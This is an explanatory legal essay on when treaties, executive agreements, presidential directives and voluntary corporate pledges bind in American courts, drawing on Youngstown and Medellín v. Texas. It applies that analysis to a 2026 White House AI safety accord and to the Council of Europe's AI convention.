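# The Domestic Legal Force of Executive Undertakings and Voluntary Pledges, from Treaties to AI Safety Commitments

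## Instruments, sources of authority and what it means for a promise to bind

A promise has domestic legal force when a country's own courts will apply it to decide a case. Many of the promises that American presidents make to other governments, or obtain from companies, lack this force. When the United States joined the United Nations in 1945, it agreed to comply with the decisions of the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. In 2004 that court held that American authorities had failed to tell 51 Mexican nationals of their right to have their consulate notified, and that the United States owed them a review of their convictions. But in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court let Texas refuse that review to one of the 51. It accepted that the ruling was an obligation under international law but held that no American court had to apply it.

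On 29 September 2026, executives of six technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

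A court need not enforce either promise, but for different reasons. The promise to the United Nations is law between states, but American courts will not apply it until Congress passes a statute. The companies' promise is not law, though contract or consumer protection law may give someone grounds to hold them to it.

### The instruments

In international law a treaty is any agreement that binds states. American usage is narrower. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service survey, uses the word only for an agreement that the Senate approves by a two-thirds vote and the president then ratifies. The president makes an executive agreement without that vote, but it binds the United States just as firmly towards the other country. Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 percent of the country's international agreements are executive agreements. Some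 rest on a statute, as the North American Free Trade Agreement did, and some on an earlier treaty. Others, called sole executive agreements, rest only on the president's constitutional powers, as did the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War.

A political commitment is a promise between governments that they do not intend to be legally binding. In the Helsinki Accords of 1975, for instance, 35 states made promises about borders, human rights and economic cooperation without creating a legal duty to keep them. The parties' intention, which officials have to infer largely from the wording, distinguishes a political commitment from an executive agreement. According to *Guidance on Legal Determinations Under the Case-Zablocki Act*, from NOAA, the federal ocean and weather agency, an international agreement is one that the parties intend to be legally binding and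 governed by international law. This definition excludes political commitments, as well as ordinary contracts between governments, which may be enforceable under a country's domestic law.

Presidents also issue directives at home. An executive order is a published directive, usually to federal agencies, and a presidential memorandum is a less formal one. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) concludes that a directive's legal effect depends on the substance of the president's action, not the document's title. It adds that both kinds of document stay in force after a change of administration until a president acts again. President Trump, for example, revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI oversight on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

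A voluntary pledge is a company's public promise to do something that no law requires of it. In September 2026, the White House produced a pledge, the Accord, and an executive order on the same day. The order, signed by Trump, directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The agencies had to follow the order, but companies could decline the Accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the meeting and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

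| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President, with two thirds of the Senate | The United States, towards the other parties | In practice the president; a later statute can override its effect at home |
| Executive agreement | President, alone or under a statute or treaty | The United States, towards the other parties | President, within any limits in the statute or treaty behind it |
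| Political commitment | President or other officials | Nobody, in law | President |
| Executive order | President | Federal agencies; others only as far as the law behind it reaches | Any later president; Congress, where the subject is within its power |
| Presidential memorandum | President | The same as an executive order | The same as an executive order |
| Voluntary pledge | A company | Nobody, in law, unless some other law attaches to it | The company |

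Who can end a treaty is unsettled because the Constitution does not address it. In 1798 Congress passed a statute declaring that four treaties with France no longer bound the United States. According to Mulligan, Congress and the president treated the power as shared through the nineteenth century. Twentieth-century presidents increasingly ended treaties alone. When President Carter did so with the Taiwan defense treaty, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel claimed that the power belongs exclusively to the president, and that Congress could not even require 120 days' notice before the United States left the Treaty on Open Skies. The office's opinions bind executive branch officials but not the courts.

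### Four questions about binding

A promise can be binding in four senses. It can bind the parties to each other, and it can be domestic law that the country's judges will apply. It can also preempt, or displace, the law of a state such as Texas. Finally, it can let a private person sue over a breach, which is called a private right of action.

The United States' promise to comply with decisions of the International Court of Justice binds it towards other members of the UN, but the promise is not domestic law. It did not displace Texas's procedural rules or give the prisoner a legal basis to sue. Some other treaty provisions are domestic law but still give private people no right to sue. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in 2008 that courts start from a presumption that international agreements create no private right of action, even when they directly benefit private people.

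A treaty can also matter a great deal to a private lawsuit without creating the plaintiff's right to sue. In *Ware v. Hylton* (1796), a British creditor sued Virginians on a debt from before the Revolution. A Virginia statute had let debtors discharge such debts by paying the state. The Supreme Court held that the peace treaty with Britain overrode the statute. The creditor's right to sue came from the debt itself.

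The treaty won in that case because of the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution. The clause makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the "supreme Law of the Land", which state judges must follow even when their own state's law conflicts. The Constitution ranks above the other two. A treaty provision that courts apply directly, called self-executing, ranks level with a federal statute, and if the two conflict the later one prevails. So if Congress passes a statute that contradicts an earlier treaty, American judges will follow the statute. The other country can still complain of a breach, because the statute changes only the law inside the United States.

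Since 1829, courts have held that some treaty provisions take effect as domestic law on their own and others require legislation from Congress, although the Supremacy Clause, read literally, would make every treaty domestic law. The clause does not mention executive agreements, executive orders or company pledges. Courts have still let some executive agreements override state law, on narrower grounds. There is no comparable argument for pledges, so the Accord alone would not displace any part of a stricter state AI safety statute.

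Other countries have different rules, since international law ordinarily leaves each state to decide how its treaties take effect at home. Scholars call a system monist if a ratified treaty enters domestic law directly, and dualist if the legislature must first pass a statute. The Netherlands is the usual example of monism and Britain of dualism. The United States mixes the two, and its courts may have to decide provision by provision whether a treaty applies directly. The labels describe only how a treaty enters domestic law. A judge in a monist country may still find a clause too vague to apply, and a dualist parliament may pass the necessary statute before the treaty takes effect. Neither label applies to a political commitment or a pledge, because there is no binding agreement to bring into domestic law.

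### The steel seizure and the president's own power

A treaty has the Senate's consent behind it. When a president acts alone, the act must get its legal force from another source. The leading American case on what that source can be is Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), which arose from a threatened steel strike.

Steel companies and their workers' union had failed since late 1951 to agree on new contracts, and on 4 April 1952 the union called a nationwide strike for one minute past midnight on 9 April. President Truman feared that a strike would threaten the supply of weapons for the Korean War. A few hours before the deadline he issued Executive Order 10340, directing the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to manage the mills for the government. Truman reported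 the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 2 June the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. et al. v. Sawyer* (1952).

Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute covered the seizure. Two allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them and said the procedure in one was too cumbersome for a crisis. Black found no authority in the Constitution either. The president's command of the armed forces did not extend to labor disputes at home, and his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed implied that someone else makes them. The government argued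 that earlier presidents had seized businesses without authority from Congress. Black replied that even if this was true, Congress had not lost its exclusive power to make the laws. Under this rule, an order compelling AI companies to hire outside auditors would need a basis in a statute or the Constitution, but a pledge to hire them does not, since the companies choose to make it.

Justice Robert Jackson joined Black's opinion but also wrote his own, and later courts have mostly used Jackson's. By 2008 the U.S. Supreme Court was calling it the accepted framework. Black drew a line between making law and executing it, while Jackson thought that presidential power grows or shrinks depending on what Congress has done about the same subject. He sorted the possibilities into three categories, which he conceded were somewhat over-simplified.

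In the first, Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The president then has all the powers of the office plus everything Congress can delegate, and anyone who challenges the act carries a heavy burden. Jackson's example was *Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Court upheld an embargo on arms sales to two South American countries at war. President Roosevelt had imposed it under a resolution of Congress.

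In the second category, Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and the president has only the powers of the office. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where Congress and the president may both have authority or it is unclear who does. He expected events to settle such cases more often than legal theory would. He cited President Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court examine the detention. The Constitution permits suspension in some circumstances but does not specify who may order it. Lincoln claimed the power despite judicial challenge, and in 1863 Congress ratified what he had done.

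In the third category, the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. The president can then rely only on the president's own power minus whatever power Congress has over the matter, so the act stands only if the subject is beyond Congress's control.

Jackson placed the steel mill seizure in the third category by elimination. The government had conceded that Congress never authorized the seizure, which ruled out the first. The second required congressional silence, but Congress had passed statutes for seizing plants that failed to fill compulsory government orders, for condemning property the government needed, and for handling strikes that threatened the wider economy. Truman had used none of them. That left the argument that seizing strike-bound industries was a matter for the president alone. The government's lawyers relied partly on the opening words of Article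 II, which vest "the executive Power" in the president, and read them as a grant of every executive power a government could have. Jackson answered that, if so, it was hard to see why the framers went on to list particular powers, some of them trifling.

A footnote in Jackson's opinion shows that parts of a single proposal can fall into different categories. In 1940 Roosevelt proposed to send Britain some aging destroyers and some small patrol boats, known as mosquito boats, that were still under construction. Congress had authorized the disposal of destroyers that were not essential to national defense but had prohibited the release of the boats. Jackson, then Attorney General, gave the advice on the proposal, and Britain got the destroyers without the boats.

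Presidents sometimes win in the third category. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports. The justices held that only the president can recognize foreign states and their borders, so Congress had no power over the matter.

The scheme is weakest where it relies on the "implied will" of Congress. No statute forbade a president to seize steel mills, but Congress had provided other remedies, and in 1947 it had voted down an amendment that would have allowed seizures in emergencies. Black cited the rejected amendment against Truman, and Jackson cited the statutes. But Congress also stayed silent after Truman twice reported the seizure to it, which could be read as consent. How a court reads inaction will often decide whether a case belongs in the second category or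 the third, and therefore who wins.

The Case-Zablocki Act, as amended in 2022, requires the Secretary of State to report binding international agreements and significant non-binding ones to Congress, with the legal authority for each. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) examined the reports published up to July 2026 and found that the State Department most often cited statutes as the authority for binding executive agreements. Those agreements would fall in Jackson's first category if the statutes do authorize them. But some of the statutes do not explicitly grant the power to make agreements, and the department generally does not explain how it interprets them.

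Other binding agreements, including a security agreement with Ukraine, rest on Article II alone, and the department cites a presidential power over the "conduct of foreign relations". That phrase does not appear in Article II, and the courts have not settled the extent of any such power. The department also cited Article II alone for every non-binding instrument, including the memorandum of understanding that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026. The weak legal basis does less harm in those cases because a non-binding memorandum changes no one's legal rights. It matters far more when a president asks a court to treat an agreement that rests on Article II alone as law.

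## How treaty text becomes law that courts apply

In an 1829 land dispute, Chief Justice John Marshall wrote the test for whether a treaty provision is self-executing. Four years later he applied it to the same sentence of the same treaty and reached the opposite result.

### One sentence in a treaty with Spain

In January 1804 Spanish officials sold a tract of land about thirty miles east of the Mississippi. The plaintiffs in *Foster v. Neilson* later bought part of it and sued the man who occupied it. The United States claimed to have acquired the region from France in 1803, and an 1804 act of Congress declared Spanish grants as late as this one void. The plaintiffs relied on the 1819 treaty in which Spain ceded Florida. Under its eighth article, Spanish grants made before 24 January 1818 "shall be ratified and confirmed to the persons in possession of the lands".

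Marshall, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, asked whether the words "shall be ratified" confirmed the grants or only pledged the United States to pass laws confirming them. He reasoned that a treaty is by nature a contract, which each government carries out by its own means. The Constitution, however, requires American courts to treat a treaty as equal to a statute "whenever it operates of itself, without the aid of any legislative provision". If a government has instead promised to perform a particular act, the legislature must carry out that promise before a court can apply the treaty. Had the article said that the grants "are hereby confirmed", it would have repealed the 1804 act. Marshall read "shall be ratified" as a promise that Congress would confirm them. Congress had confirmed many Spanish claims but had passed no general law for the area where this tract lay, so the plaintiffs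 lost.

*United States v. Percheman* (1833) involved the same article. Juan Percheman, an officer in the Spanish service, had received 2,000 acres in East Florida in 1815 for helping to defend the province. American land commissioners rejected his claim, a territorial court upheld it, and the government appealed. This time the U.S. Supreme Court considered the treaty's Spanish text, which was as authoritative as the English. In translation, it provided that the grants "shall remain" ratified and confirmed, which requires no further act. Marshall now held that the English words usually promise future legislation but could also mean that the treaty confirmed the grants "by force of the instrument itself". He adopted the second reading because it made the two versions agree without straining either, and Percheman kept his land.

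The result in *Foster* lasted four years, but courts still use its test. They have, however, used "self-executing" in different senses. In a 1995 article, the legal scholar Carlos Vázquez distinguished four reasons why a court might refuse to apply a treaty without a statute. The treaty's makers may have intended a statute to come first, the wording may be too vague for a judge to apply, the Constitution may reserve the subject to Congress, or the treaty may give private people no right to sue. In *Medellín v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court defined a self-executing treaty as one that automatically takes effect as federal law upon ratification.

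### The arrest of José Medellín and the *Avena* judgment

José Medellín, a Mexican national who had lived in the United States since preschool, took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston in June 1993. Police arrested him a few days later, and he signed a confession within about three hours. The police warned him of his right to silence but did not tell him he could have the Mexican consulate notified. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which the United States ratified in 1969, requires authorities to tell a detained foreigner about that right. A Texas court convicted Medellín of capital murder and sentenced him to death.

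He first raised the missing notice after his direct appeal had failed. That was too late under Texas procedure, because a defendant forfeits any claim not raised at trial or on direct appeal. The state court added that he had not shown that the omission affected his conviction or sentence. Mexico had meanwhile sued the United States before the International Court of Justice over 52 of its nationals, under a protocol to the Vienna Convention that gave the international court jurisdiction over disputes about the convention. In its 2004 judgment, *Avena*, the international court required the United States to review the cases of 51 of them regardless of state forfeiture rules, but let it choose how.

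President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum calling on state courts to give effect to the ruling, and a week later the United States withdrew from the protocol. In 2006 the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed with the international court's reading of the Convention. It held in *Sanchez-Llamas v. Oregon*, a case about people whom *Avena* did not name, that state forfeiture rules still applied. Medellín therefore could not win on the Convention and had to show that the *Avena* judgment was itself federal law that overrode the Texas rule limiting second applications for habeas corpus. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals held that it was not, and in 2008 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three.

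### "Undertakes to comply"

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for five of the six. The international obligation was undisputed, so he looked for a treaty that made the judgment domestic law. In his view the protocol did not, because it gave the international court jurisdiction without mentioning what a losing country must do. A government can agree to appear before a tribunal without agreeing to obey it. As an example, Roberts cited the North American Free Trade Agreement, under which a settlement would only "normally" follow a panel's recommendations.

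The duty to obey comes from Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply with the decision" in any case to which it is a party. The executive branch had read this as a commitment that the political branches would act in the future, and Roberts adopted that reading. He wrote that the article does not provide that the United States "shall" or "must" comply, and that it is not a directive to domestic courts.

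If a country disobeys a judgment, Article 94 lets the other side go to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts took this as evidence that the president and the Senate had kept the option of not complying when they joined the UN. If judgments were automatically law in American courts, Mexico would not need the Security Council, and the United States could not use its veto to avoid complying. Roberts also noted that the international court's statute makes its decisions binding only between the parties to a case, which are always states, so Medellín was not a party.

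Roberts found support in the practice of other countries. The protocol had 47 parties and the Convention 171, yet neither Medellín nor his supporters could name one that treated the international court's judgments as binding in its own courts. The closest candidate was Morocco, where a court had held the opposite. But these totals include dualist countries such as Britain, whose courts do not apply treaties directly, so the lack of such rulings there is little evidence of what Article 94 means. The useful comparison is with countries whose courts can apply treaties directly, and the opinion does not consider them separately.

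### Justice Breyer's factors and Justice Stevens's middle course

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with Justices David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought the majority was looking for words that treaties almost never contain. Countries differ on whether a treaty needs a statute before courts can apply it, so negotiators have little reason to write a clause on the subject and are unlikely to agree on one. Breyer listed 29 cases in which the U.S. Supreme Court had held or assumed that a treaty provision was self-executing, 12 of which set aside state or territorial law or policy. He found only two that went the other way, one of them *Foster*.

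He drew several practical questions from these cases. One is whether the subject matter suits a court. Courts ordinarily handle clauses on property, inheritance or injury claims, but a promise to end hostilities is a matter for the political branches. Another is whether the clause gives individuals specific rights under standards that a judge can apply. A court should also ask whether enforcing the clause would require it to invent a new kind of lawsuit or bring it into conflict with Congress or the president.

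Breyer would have enforced *Avena* on that approach. The Vienna Convention gives individuals a precise right, and the State Department had told the Senate in 1969 that the Convention needed no legislation. *Avena* required a hearing on whether a procedural error had harmed a defendant, a kind of hearing criminal courts routinely hold. Texas law already provided a cause of action, and the president favored enforcement. Breyer also pointed to the Charter's equally valid Spanish text, much as the Court had relied on a treaty's Spanish text in *Percheman*. The Charter's phrase "compromete a cumplir" expresses a present obligation to carry something out. He asked what sense it made to accept a self-executing duty, promise to treat a tribunal's reading of it as final, and then deny that reading any effect in court. About 70 American treaties, many of them commercial, have similar terms for referring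 disputes to the international court.

Roberts replied that seven reasons taken together gave no guidance to anyone. Senators voting on a treaty would not know whether they were making domestic law until a judge told them, perhaps decades later. If a treaty could be law for one judgment and not for the next, judges would in effect be making the law. He rejected the claim that the decision made the 70 treaties useless, because judgments under them would still bind the United States internationally and Congress could give those judgments domestic effect. Congress has done this for other tribunals, including through a statute that requires federal courts to enforce certain investment awards as if they were final judgments of a state court.

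This exchange leaves it unclear how explicit a treaty must be about its domestic effect. Roberts denied that he required "talismanic words", and he accepted earlier cases that had enforced trade and inheritance treaties that lacked them. But he also wrote that a president who wants a treaty to have domestic effect can ensure that it contains language "plainly providing for domestic enforceability". A lower court can cite the opinion either for relying on a treaty's ordinary meaning or for requiring something close to an express statement, though the first approach fits the older cases better.

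Justice John Paul Stevens supplied the sixth vote but rejected part of the majority's reasoning. He agreed with Breyer that there is no presumption against self-execution and that the Convention itself is self-executing. He placed "undertakes to comply" between the clearer wording of two other treaties. The Law of the Sea Convention, which the United States has not ratified, makes certain decisions enforceable "in the same manner as judgments or orders of the highest court" of the country concerned. In the International Plant Protection Convention, governments "undertake to adopt the legislative, technical and administrative measures" it describes. Stevens left the choice to the political branches because the phrase matched neither treaty and some of the international court's judgments would be politically sensitive.

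He also reminded Texas that it had caused the original breach and could easily cure the new one. Oklahoma had complied with *Avena* in 2004. Its courts stayed the execution of Osbaldo Torres, another of the 51, and held a hearing, and the governor commuted his sentence to life without parole. Congress passed no statute to carry out *Avena*, and Texas executed Medellín on 5 August 2008.

### What scholars and the Restatement made of it

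Constitutional historians disagreed about the Supremacy Clause before 2008. Martin Flaherty argued in 1999 that the framers wrote it to make ratified treaties self-executing, because states had defied the peace treaty with Britain. John Yoo argued the same year that the framers expected Congress to legislate where a treaty touched subjects within its power. Yoo's view gives a say to the House of Representatives, which votes on statutes but not on treaties.

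After the decision, Vázquez argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that the Supremacy Clause creates a presumption in favor of self-execution, which only a clear statement should overcome. He tried to reconcile *Medellín* with this presumption by treating Article 94 as an unusual promise that leaves a government discretion over how to respond. Curtis Bradley, in the *American Journal of International Law*, defended the focus on what American treaty-makers intended and saw no basis for a presumption. In *The Death of Treaty Supremacy* (2016), David Sloss argued that treaties automatically bound the states until the middle of the twentieth century, when lawyers who feared that the UN Charter's human rights clauses would strike down state segregation laws began to treat that effect as optional. If he is right, the majority's "time-honored" method is much younger than *Foster*. But the Court in *Foster*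 did look at the treaty's wording, so the history does not support Breyer's list of factors either.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often consult but need not follow. Its *Restatement (Fourth)* of foreign relations law, published in 2018, takes a position between the two opinions. It says a court should ask whether a provision's text and context are consistent with the president and the Senate having understood that judges would apply it directly. The considerations include whether the provision is precise and obligatory enough for a judge to use, which resembles Breyer's approach, and whether it was meant to work immediately or after further measures, which is Marshall's question. The Restatement recognizes no general presumption either way. If the Senate has specified whether judges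 can apply the provision directly, courts should defer to it.

The Senate often specifies whether a treaty is self-executing. When it approved the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it declared that the treaty's substantive articles "are not self-executing". In 2004 the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that, because of this declaration, the Covenant created no obligations enforceable in federal court. Since *Medellín* the Senate has generally stated whether it considers a treaty self-executing, and it has declared that many extradition and tax treaties are.

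Supporters of these declarations argue that because the Senate can refuse a treaty altogether, it can also consent on a condition. Critics answer that the Constitution, not the Senate, makes treaties the law of the land. *Doe v. Braden*, a U.S. Supreme Court decision from the 1850s, partly supports the first view. When Spain ratified the 1819 treaty, its king annexed a declaration that three large land grants were void, and the Court held that such a written declaration binds as if it were part of the treaty. But both governments had accepted the king's declaration, and it changed what the treaty did. A declaration of non-self-execution concerns only American courts, and the other parties have no reason to agree or object.

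### Congress's part: overriding, interpreting and implementing

Only a self-executing treaty can displace an earlier federal statute, which is why the 1804 act defeated the plaintiffs in *Foster* even though the treaty came fifteen years later. But judges are slow to find a conflict between a treaty and a statute. In *Cook v. United States* (1933), the Coast Guard had seized a British ship carrying liquor off Massachusetts. A customs statute allowed boarding within twelve miles of the coast, but a later treaty with Britain set a shorter limit for slow ships. Congress then re-enacted the statute unchanged. The Court ruled for the ship's owner because repeating the old words did not by itself show that Congress intended to abandon the treaty.

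*Cook* follows a canon, or rule of interpretation, from *Murray v. Schooner Charming Betsy* (1804). An act of Congress then barred people living in the United States or under its protection from trading with France. A navy captain seized a schooner whose owner was born in Connecticut but had become a Danish subject. Marshall held that courts should not read an act of Congress to violate international law if any other reading is possible, and he read this one not to cover the owner. The canon gives a treaty some influence even where no one can enforce it directly. Whether it should do so for treaties that are not self-executing is disputed. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, argued in 2010 that it should not, because such a treaty would enter domestic law by interpretation after its makers had kept it out. The opposing argument is that the canon exists to keep the country from breaching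 its obligations by accident, and the country can breach a treaty whether or not it is self-executing.

Congress can also pass legislation to implement a treaty, sometimes on subjects it could not otherwise regulate. Lower courts had struck down a 1913 statute protecting migratory birds because they thought the Constitution left wild birds to the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the same birds, and Congress passed a new statute to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing the new statute. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld it. Justice Holmes wrote that if the treaty was valid, so was a law that was a necessary and proper means of executing it.

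The objection to *Holland* is that a president and a foreign government could together enlarge the powers of Congress. The Supreme Court nearly decided the question in *Bond v. United States* (2014). A Pennsylvania woman had spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door knob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on the thumb. Federal prosecutors charged her under the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Court unanimously threw out the conviction, but six justices did so by reading the statute narrowly, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to reach a purely local assault. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have rejected Holmes's reasoning outright. *Holland* therefore stands, but an implementing statute must at least be clearly worded if it is to intrude on matters that states usually handle. A federal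 AI statute would rarely need to rely on *Holland*, because Congress's ordinary power over interstate commerce covers most of the industry.

### Both tests on the European AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The Council describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It covers the use of AI by public authorities and, less directly, by private companies. The table applies both approaches from *Medellín* to four clauses of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024).

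| Clause | What each party promises | Roberts's reading of text | Breyer's factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1(2) | It "shall adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" | Not self-executing | Not self-executing: choosing the measures is political work |
| Article 10(2) | It "undertakes to adopt or maintain measures aimed at overcoming inequalities" | Not self-executing | Not self-executing: no standard for a judge to apply |
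| Article 15(1) | It "shall ensure" that "effective procedural guarantees" are available to people whose rights AI significantly affects | Probably not self-executing | Arguable: individual rights and familiar court work, but a loose standard |
| Article 15(2) | It "shall seek to ensure" that people are notified when they are dealing with an AI system | Not self-executing | Probably not: a concrete duty, but only a promise to try |

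Under Roberts's approach, Article 1(2) is the main reason the convention would need legislation before courts could apply it. It governs the whole convention, and it closely matches the plant protection clause that Stevens used as his model of a treaty needing legislation. The word "shall" does not change this. Roberts remarked on the absence of that word from Article 94 of the UN Charter, but the land grant clause in *Foster* contained it and was still held to need legislation, because it committed a government to act later. Article 6 adds that each party is to implement the convention's principles "in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system".

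Article 15(1) is the best candidate for direct application. Suppose a state agency relies on an algorithm to cut someone's disability benefits, and the claimant cites the article in state court. Breyer would note that the clause protects individuals and that judges hear disputes about fair procedure every day. But the article requires guarantees "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law", so a judge would have to take the standard from law already in force. The claimant would do better to argue from the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

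The notice clause in Article 15(2) of the AI convention resembles the duty in Medellín's case, since both concern telling a person a simple fact. But the Vienna Convention requires the authorities to inform a detainee "without delay", while the AI convention only requires governments to "seek to ensure" notice "as appropriate for the context". Most of the chatbots concerned also belong to private companies, which are not parties to the convention. A clause giving every person the right to be told, before an exchange begins, that they are talking to a machine would be much more likely to pass both tests.

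Other provisions support the same conclusion, some more strongly than others. Article 29 leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means, which recalls Roberts's argument from the Security Council. This is weak evidence by itself, since American courts apply old commercial treaties whose parties also settle their disputes by diplomacy. Article 33 matters more for the benefits claimant. It lets a federal country limit its obligations to fit its own division of powers, and on some matters within the states' control the central government need only inform the states and encourage them to act. The State Department did much the same in 2001, after an earlier consular ruling in favor of Germany, when it wrote to states encouraging them to consider the Vienna Convention in clemency decisions. Article 34 forbids any other reservation, but it probably allows a Senate declaration of non-self-execution,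 which would not change what the United States owes the other parties.

The Council of Europe's AI convention does not yet give American courts any law to apply. The United States signed it on 5 September 2024 but had not ratified it by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Of the 21 signatories, only the European Union had ratified it, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Until the United States is bound, a judge has little reason under the *Charming Betsy* canon to read an American statute to fit the convention.

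A party must also choose whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with them. When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act, a regulation it had already adopted in June 2024. European companies will have to comply with that regulation and answer to the authorities that enforce it. Companies in the United States would have comparable duties only if Congress, a state legislature or an agency with the necessary power imposed them.

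## Whether a presidential memorandum can supply the missing law

A president who wants to carry out a treaty promise that is not self-executing ordinarily has to ask Congress for a statute. George W. Bush tried to comply with the *Avena* judgment without one. On 28 February 2005, eleven months after the judgment, he signed a memorandum to Attorney General Alberto Gonzales on how the United States would comply.

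The White House's *Compliance with the Decision of the International Court of Justice in Avena* (2005) has only two paragraphs. In one, Bush noted that the United States had joined the Vienna Convention and its protocol. In the other, he cited his authority under the Constitution and laws and declared that the country would meet its obligations "by having State courts give effect to the decision" in cases filed by the 51 Mexican nationals, "in accordance with general principles of comity". Comity is the respect that courts show one another's rulings as a courtesy, so it is an odd basis for a command. Bush cited no particular statute or constitutional clause, and he did not address the memorandum to any governor or state judge.

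Lawyers were unsure what kind of document the memorandum was. In *The Medellin Memorandum from the President* (2005), a contributor to the international law blog Opinio Juris, who had first taken it for an executive order, corrected the mistake and asked what effect it could have on state courts. According to *President Bush's Directive on Foreigners Under Arrest* (Quigley, 2008), a critique of the Supreme Court's ruling, Gonzales did not act on the memorandum. It came before judges because José Medellín relied on it in a new application to the Texas courts. The U.S. Supreme Court, which had already agreed to hear his earlier appeal, dismissed that appeal so that Texas could decide first.

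The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals was willing to assume that the memorandum amounted to an executive order. It accepted that a president can settle a dispute with another country in a way that binds the states, but only through an executive agreement with that country. Bush had made no such agreement with Mexico. By this reasoning, a short exchange of letters between the two governments might have changed the result. The U.S. Supreme Court instead asked whether the president had any authority to do what the memorandum attempted.

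### Four arguments for the memorandum

The Bush administration agreed with Texas that the *Avena* judgment did not bind state courts by itself, but argued that the president could make it binding and had done so. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the president's reasons were "plainly compelling": Americans arrested abroad depend on the same Convention, and relations with Mexico were at stake. But the U.S. Supreme Court, citing the steel seizure case, held that these reasons did not give the president the legal power he claimed, which had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution.

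The administration first argued that because the treaties oblige the United States to comply with *Avena*, they implicitly authorize the president to carry out that obligation. This would put the memorandum in the first of Justice Jackson's *Youngstown* categories, for acts that Congress has authorized. Roberts answered that the Constitution offers two ways to turn an international promise into domestic law. The president can negotiate a self-executing treaty and win the consent of two thirds of the Senate, or Congress can pass an implementing statute. Both require the president and legislators to act together. If the president could convert a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law, he would be making law alone.

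The administration also argued that Congress had acquiesced by not objecting when presidents dealt with earlier rulings of the International Court of Justice without asking it. Roberts replied that acquiescence helps a president only in Jackson's second category, where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and that no earlier president had used such a ruling to override state law.

| International Court of Justice case | What followed in the United States |
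|---|---|
| Morocco (1952), on the status of Americans living there | American courts did not enforce the ruling |
| Gulf of Maine (1984), on the sea boundary with Canada | NOAA issued a rule that complied with the boundary |
| Nicaragua (1986), on reparations for military action | The president refused to comply |
| Paraguay (1998), an interim order to halt the execution of Angel Breard | The Secretary of State asked Virginia's governor for a delay, and Virginia executed Breard |
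| Germany (2001), on prisoners not told of their consular rights | The State Department encouraged states to consider the Convention in clemency decisions |

The Breard case weakened the administration's argument most. In 1998 government lawyers had told the Supreme Court that the federal system left them "only persuasion" and no "legal compulsion" over a state's criminal cases. Roberts treated this as precedent against their new position. The statute that lets the president represent the country before the United Nations and its court did not help the administration either, because representing the country abroad is different from making law at home.

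The administration's other main argument was that the president had a general power, independent of the treaties, to resolve international disputes. It relied on Supreme Court decisions since 1937 upholding executive agreements that settled claims between Americans and foreign governments or nationals, sometimes overriding state law. Roberts confined these decisions to civil claims, where Congress had known of the practice and tolerated it for about two hundred years. The memorandum had no such history. The government had called it "unprecedented action" in an earlier case and could not name any previous presidential directive to state courts. This one would have made them reopen final judgments in criminal law, which the Constitution leaves mainly to the states.

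Medellín's lawyers also defended the memorandum under the president's duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The administration did not make this argument, and Roberts called that a wise concession. The clause lets a president carry out existing laws, and *Avena* was not domestic law.

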